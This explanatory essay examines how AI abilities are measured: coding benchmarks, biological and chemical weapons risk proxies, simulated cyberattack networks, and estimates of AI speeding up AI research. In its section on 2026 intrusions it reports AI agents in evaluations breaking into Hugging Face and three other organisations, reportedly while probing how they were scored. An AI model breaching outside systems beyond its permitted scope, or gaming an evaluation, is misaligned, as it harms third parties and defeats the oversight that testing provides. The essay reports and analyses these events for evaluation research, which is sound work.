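OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. Some models could reproduce details of the official solution from a short prompt. This exposure raises scores, while the flawed tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. They may even combine, because a model that remembers the official solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct answer. On the flawed problems, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

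Replacing a benchmark helps only if someone checks the replacement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro as well and reported faults.

Other tests have the opposite fault and pass agents that have not done the task. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, because the correct final state was sometimes the same as the starting state.

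These faults matter most when models have similar scores. If two models score 81% and 83%, the flawed tests or a few remembered solutions could easily account for the gap.

### From more code to more software

Field studies avoid artificial tasks by following what developers produce at work. In 2026, He and colleagues studied 802 developers and found that their code submissions had reached 2.09 times the baseline. This count doesn't show whether each submission is as useful as before, because developers can split the same work into smaller pieces, and some submissions may only repair mistakes in earlier ones.

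In another 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked work from coding through to software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and there was no corresponding increase in downloads.

One reason the effect shrinks is that writing code is only part of making software. Developers also have to decide what to build, review changes, test the product and fix problems that users report. If writing code takes a share *w* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it *s* times faster, the number of releases per year rises by a factor of

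1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w*/*s*).

A 180% increase in activity means 2.8 times as much. If AI made coding 2.8 times faster and coding was 36% of the work, releases would rise by a factor of 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or 1.30. This matches the observed 30% increase, but other explanations are possible. The additional code may be less valuable than what developers wrote before, or they may be putting more into each release. The 180% is also the top of a range, so the typical loss between coding and release may be smaller.

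Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56% in this example, unless AI also helped with the other 64% of the work. More code can slow that work, because each extra submission takes time to review. An agent that writes code that maintainers would reject could increase the number of submissions while delaying the next release.

A developer might publish twice as many apps without getting more downloads, because downloads depend on what users want. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because an update that fixes a serious fault can be valuable to existing users without attracting new ones. To find out whether AI helps existing users, a company would have to measure something closer to what they need, such as how often the software fails or how long they wait for a repair.

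## Safe tests as measures of dangerous abilities

A company can find out how useful a coding model is by watching developers use it, but nobody can safely run such an experiment to find out whether a model would help someone cause mass harm. Evaluators want to measure *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

Researchers use safer tasks instead of testing dangerous abilities directly. In biology, these tasks can be roughly ordered from least to most direct. In the least direct, a model answers questions about background knowledge. Next, it answers questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and then novices answer such questions with a model's help. In the most direct, novices use a model while doing harmless work in a real laboratory. Inferring a dangerous ability from the more direct tests takes fewer assumptions, but those tests cost more and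 take longer.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version with 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. A public quiz about making weapons could help an attacker, so the questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge: what someone would learn first, neighbouring topics and separate components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive.

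WMDP scores are an indirect measure of a model's ability to help an attacker, because the test uses nearby knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and dangerous knowledge as a proxy for that ability. Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. They don't claim that a model with a high score is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the long series of steps that a weapon requires.

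WMDP was also designed to test *unlearning*, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model, and researchers still use it this way. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, looks for methods that lower a model's WMDP score while preserving its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. A low score is harder to interpret when it is the goal of training, because a measure becomes less reliable when people optimize for it (Goodhart's law). If a developer trains a model until its WMDP score falls to the 25% expected from guessing, the model may have lost the dangerous knowledge, or it may only have stopped correctly answering questions like those in WMDP.

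### Questions about failed experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025, is closer to laboratory work. Its questions are about diagnosing problems in virology experiments. The writers chose questions whose answers people can't simply look up and often need to have learned through practice.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) consider VCT much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often reminded them of a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, models look for errors that the designers inserted into published instructions. Ho and Berg criticise this part because a real user could look up the correct version.

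Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities, partly because of how the test is scored. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with 4 to 10 statements, where an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. Tossing a coin for each statement would succeed 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% of the time with 10. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get full marks on about 22% of questions with 5 statements.

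By September 2026 the best models were far above the experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a VCT score of 58%. A model would need about 90% accuracy per statement to reach that score on 5-statement questions. Differences of a few points between models mean little, though. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on Anthropic's old version of the test, but Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55% on the updated version.

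Scores also depend on which questions a developer uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only 107 of the 279 questions, because the others require images. Experts scored 21.1% on these text questions, so they seem about as hard for people as the full set. But they don't test how well a model interprets a photograph of a failed experiment, a skill that could matter a great deal in a laboratory.

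### Novices answering questions with AI

A high score shows what a model can do when a tester asks it expert questions. Zhang and colleagues studied what novices could do with models from mid-2025. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with or without AI, and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest.

Novices with AI scored 27.7% on VCT, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues say that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect.

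Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better virologists. The sample was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, alternately with and without AI, while 47 others did the longer computing tasks.

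The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, AI systems alone scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices using AI. A company that judged uplift from the model's own score would have overestimated how much the model helped these novices.

On one long virology task, AI gave novices no clear advantage. They scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. If finding the right source is the hardest part of a task, AI may add little for someone who already has that source.

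### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

Hands-on laboratory work is the closest of these proxies to the target. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet. In the other, 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous requests turned off.

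Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The Animal Rule similarly lets monkeypox in monkeys stand in for smallpox in people. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

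The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 people without it (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having made success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Other results favoured the AI group. On four of the five tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get further, though few finished.

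Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people can do a task with the internet alone, 28% would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

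Small gains could compound over a long project. If AI raised the success rate 1.4-fold on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.7-fold. The trial showed no sign of this, since the same statistical model estimated a 1.3-fold rise for the three core tasks together. But a real weapons project would have many more than three steps, and the trial can't show what would happen over all of them.

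### Why the written and laboratory results differ

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| VCT questions, answered by novices | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The models' age doesn't explain this gap, because Zhang and Hong used many of the same ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. But it does limit what the laboratory trial can show about models released since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

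Low statistical power is part of the explanation. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on the written tasks. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 23%, or 17 people instead of the 4 who succeeded.

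Hands-on skill is another likely reason. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading. But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Experts had expected it to make growing cells hard, yet novices did better at that than at any other core task, and AI seemed to help most there.

Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one or think of the right follow-up question. VCT questions already include technical details written by an expert, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask.

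Some participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can be useful. This explanation is plausible but has little direct support, because people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Better training might have helped more than encouraging more frequent use.

### Ruling an ability out and establishing it

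A proxy task can provide good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not that it has one. If the task is a necessary part of the dangerous activity, a model that can't do the task can't do the whole activity, while a model that can do it may still fail at another part. Failure is weaker evidence if elicitation was poor, for instance because the budget was too small.

Suppose that before testing we think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The table shows how a test result should change that estimate, using made-up pass rates.

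| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after failing | Chance of danger after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| Easy, poor elicitation | 60% | 40% | 7% | 14% |
| Hard, good elicitation | 50% | 2% | 5% | 74% |

If a model fails the easy test, that is very reassuring when elicitation is good, but much less so when it is poor. In either case, a pass only slightly changes the estimate of whether the model is dangerous, because many safe models pass too. As models improve, nearly all of them pass, and the test then provides almost no information. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that WMDP and LAB-Bench were already close to this point.

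A hard test can show that a model has a dangerous ability when an easy test can't. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked researchers in early 2025 for tests that could "rule in" serious risks as well as rule them out. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives the example of a model that scores among the top 1% in a Biology Olympiad. Some people would see this as a sign that the model could soon teach terrorists, while others would say that it can only repeat what anyone could find online. A harder test could settle more of that argument, but tasks become less safe to set as they get closer to the dangerous activity.

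Harder tests also need a comparison group. If novices succeed at a task just as often without AI, the AI system isn't helping them, though the task may still be worryingly easy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) therefore calls for tests with clear controls under realistic conditions. VCT scores for a model working alone meet neither requirement, while the laboratory trial has clear controls and more realistic conditions.

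The laboratory trial still can't cleanly rule out uplift, because it was easier than a real attack in some respects and harder in others. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They also divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants worked alone, couldn't study at home and had only eight weeks. A more determined group with more time might have got more out of the same models.

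### What developers do when a model passes

When a model does well on a test that can't prove it is dangerous, its developer has to decide whether to add protections anyway. Anthropic added them for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. Ho and Berg thought the public tests were weak evidence that the model could help amateurs develop weapons, but agreed with the precaution for the same reason.

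Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known weapons and use them.
- **CB-2:** the model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons.

For CB-1, Anthropic chose the score that would count as notable on each automated test. On VCT, that score was the experts' average of 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 passed it. The model also scored 81% and 87% on two longer virology tasks, where the notable score was 80%. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1, and "conservatively" treats it as though it does. The company filters out dangerous requests and restricts access to the version with fewer filters. It had put Opus 5 in the same category in July.

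Anthropic gives less weight to a third test, which measures whether models can design DNA that would evade suppliers' checks. The automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept others that wouldn't. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but these errors make both high and low scores hard to interpret. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

CB-2 is harder to judge from automated scores, so Anthropic relied more on people. Biology experts used the model to develop scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0. No expert gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

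A more worrying result came from a harmless exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general biologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, every team had the model, so the exercise didn't measure how much it helped, and METR's trial with software developers showed that people can badly misjudge this.

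Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, mainly because the model's original ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, had called the same decision "much less clear" than for previous models.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but criticised the evidence. The expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check. On one biological design task, the model had a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50, while the skilled people it was compared with had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A larger budget might have produced a higher score, which matters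 because Anthropic is trying to rule the ability out.

OpenAI has taken similar precautions over cyberattacks. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber ability without having established that the model did, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In August, it said it couldn't rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had named Astra its first model at that level.

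### Simulated networks as a proxy for cyberattacks

A safe test can resemble the dangerous activity much more closely in cybersecurity than in biology. Testers can build a private network out of ordinary software and let a model attack it from start to finish, so they don't have to replace the main activity with a harmless one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

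Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that includes industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that this wasn't evidence of weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. More generally, a failed test is evidence only about the abilities that the model had a chance to use.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because even one success shows that the model can complete the attack under those conditions.

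AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulated ones had no staff or software responding to the attack and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI is now building networks with active defences.

AISI also runs shorter cyber tasks to track progress, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It knows this limit understates what models can do, but keeping it fixed lets AISI compare newer models with older ones. A developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability should instead keep raising the limit until the results stop improving. In the simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

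### What the 2026 intrusions can confirm

AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026 during tests that were supposed to be safe. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

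These intrusions confirm AISI's main inference, that AI agents can get into some real systems and not only artificial networks. The evidence for proxies in biology is weaker, because no known incident of this kind has tested them.

The intrusions don't confirm the success rates in the simulations. Four known breaches could be the result of 8 attempts or 8,000, and organisations that kept an agent out may never have noticed the attempt. The breached systems may also have been unusually weak. The agents worked under different conditions from those in AISI's tests. Hundreds of them took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the models Anthropic named were not the one AISI tested in April and May.

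The incidents are also poor evidence of uplift. No criminal was directing the agents, so the incidents don't show how much a model would help a novice attacker, or whether a skilled attacker would have done just as well without a model. METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

That behaviour is evidence about what models do when nobody has asked them to attack an outside system. Completing a simulated attack on instruction shows only that a model has the ability, not how it will use it. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" in July to "low" in September, citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

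Investigators could use the incidents for a small calibration study. They would need to run the same models on the simulated networks, then use the agents' logs to count all the outside systems the agents tried to enter, including those they failed to enter. Comparing the two success rates would show whether the simulations were too easy, at least for the kinds of system the agents happened to attack.

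## Indirect measures of how far AI speeds up AI research

Evaluators need time to test each new model for dangerous abilities before a stronger one replaces it. If AI speeds up AI research, they will have less time, so a company might set a safety threshold, such as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. To apply it, the company has to know how much AI is speeding up its own research.

### A comparison that no laboratory can observe

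The target is a ratio:

speed-up = pace of progress with AI / pace the same laboratory would have reached without AI.

A laboratory can try to measure how fast its research is going, but it can't observe how fast the research would have gone in the same months, with the same staff and chips, without help from AI. The laboratory's own past is a poor substitute because so much else has changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so progress might have sped up even if no researcher had used AI.

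A company could randomly assign some teams to work without AI, but it would have to slow part of its research while competitors carried on. Those teams would also still benefit from ideas and code that other teams had produced with AI. METR's trials with software developers showed that many people now refuse to work without AI.

### Counting code

The most familiar proxy is the share of code that AI writes. Google has reported 75%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports more than 80% for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines entering its main codebase that it can attribute to its Claude models. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

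The share of code that AI writes can overstate the share of research time it saves. Researchers also spend time choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, and AI may write code that nobody would otherwise have written. For example, if an engineer still writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 400 lines of extra tools, AI writes 80% of the code, but the engineer's original work takes as long as before.

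Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Without AI, probably nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so they were extra work and didn't bring Anthropic's next model forward by four years.

Code per engineer has the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This makes it less likely that output rose simply because Anthropic hired more productive people. They also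 found that even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some of the time that AI saves in producing work therefore goes into checking it.

### From a faster task to a faster laboratory

The formula that related faster coding to software releases also applies to research. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

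1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

*f* is a share of the time the work would take without AI. If *f* is 0.8 and *s* is 50, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6. If *f* is 0.26 and *s* is still 50, the speed-up is 1/(0.74 + 0.0052), or about 1.3. Even an infinite *s* would raise these results only to 5 and 1.35.

With an *s* of 50, using Anthropic's 80% code share as *f* would give a research speed-up of 4.6. But if writing code took 30% of researchers' time, and AI took over 80% of that, *f* would be 0.24 and the speed-up about 1.3. To double the pace of research, AI would have to take over work that used to fill 51% of researchers' time.

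The formula also assumes that researchers do tasks one at a time and that only their time limits progress. If they are waiting for chips to run experiments, doubling the speed of their own work may make research much less than twice as fast.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

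According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. An obvious weakness is that the company's own models rate their contribution. Outside experts could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the tasks.

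The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement could have pushed them all over it at once.

The 26% isn't a share of time either, and it leaves out the help AI gives when it only collaborates. To see how much this omission matters, suppose the percentages were shares of time, and AI sped up the 26% it leads by a factor of 50, left 10% unchanged and collaborated on the other 64%.

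| Speed-up on collaborative work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| 1.2 times | 1.6 |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 2.4 |

The same index value is consistent with anything from a small speed-up to more than a doubling, depending on a number the index doesn't measure.

### A fixed training task and staff estimates

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

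The figure of 52 is how much faster the code runs, not how much sooner a researcher finishes, so it would be a mistake to use it as *s* in the formula. Anthropic also warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't carry over to real training runs. The test is useful for comparing models on one task with a clear score, but it doesn't measure how much of a researcher's job consists of such tasks.

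Staff surveys come closer to measuring the speedup because respondents estimate how much they would have produced without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes.

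Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that staff labour sped up by a factor of about 1.55, and suggests that well-informed employees would agree more with 1.5x than with 4x. There is good reason to doubt the 4x figure, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers.

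Better questions may not be enough as people get used to AI. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Someone in that position has little recent experience to draw on when asked to imagine working without AI.

### Whole research projects without human help

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does the parts of research that have no automatic score. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

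The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the research questions. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and clearly rejected both. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their money. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and in dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research design. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they got a similar result.

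Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the papers had such serious faults that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. An agent that fails when it works alone could still save a researcher weeks of engineering on a study the researcher designed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models couldn't replace researchers, but we can learn little from it about how much faster researchers work with them. The same limit applies to Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal research tasks, which is that agents' reliability on real work has hardly improved.

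Anthropic has more favourable evidence about judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers took an unhelpful detour. It then showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model acted as judge and could see how the session ended. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for an earlier model. But Anthropic chose these moments because the human went wrong, and at 127 moments when the human chose well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

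### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to check whether new models are improving faster, rather than looking at individual tasks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

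The fullest outside check came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, they estimated capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Their overall range was 1.3 to 3.

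Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who can test only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, which is not the ratio that defines speed-up. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without the added AI help would have been about 1.18. That help would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. This estimate leaves out the help that researchers already got from AI in the earlier period.

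The estimate is also a ratio of two slopes, so it is valid only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which benchmark scores can't establish. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gains, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with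 the company's analysis in the coming weeks.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". The estimate alone isn't enough to tell whether she is right, because its interval extends well above and below the threshold of two. But if a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards in time, a company shouldn't wait to act until the whole interval is above it.

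### When faster research would sustain itself

A laboratory can work twice as fast as before without its progress continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

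(return to research effort) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each term is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The researchers set the first term at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

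Nobody has measured the second term well. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Since 4 is about 1.09¹⁶, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. With Redwood Research's figure of 1.55, each point would have added only about 3%.

An average can hide a recent rise, though. If each of the first eight points had added 4% and each of the last eight 15%, the total gain would still be about fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They add that such an acceleration might be limited to tasks that are easy to check, or stopped by a shortage of compute.

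### Trends and better measures

Anthropic gives more weight to the trend in its measures than to any single value. It says every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve. It also argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never learned to choose good research questions, because most progress comes from incremental work.

As with METR's time horizons, a constant bias wouldn't affect the trend, but the bias in these measures can change. Code share can't rise above 100%, however much faster research becomes, and staff may get worse at imagining work without AI. The agreement between the trends is good evidence that AI's contribution is growing, but it's a poor guide to how close a laboratory is to a particular threshold.

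Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for companies to track, including how researchers divide their time, which would give a much better estimate of *f* than code share does. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI models. OpenAI has reported that the share of research compute used by its internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, but the current share can't be calculated without the starting share.

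Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability adds to researchers' productivity. A laboratory could give some researchers its newest model and others the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part. The trial would directly estimate the second term in their formula.
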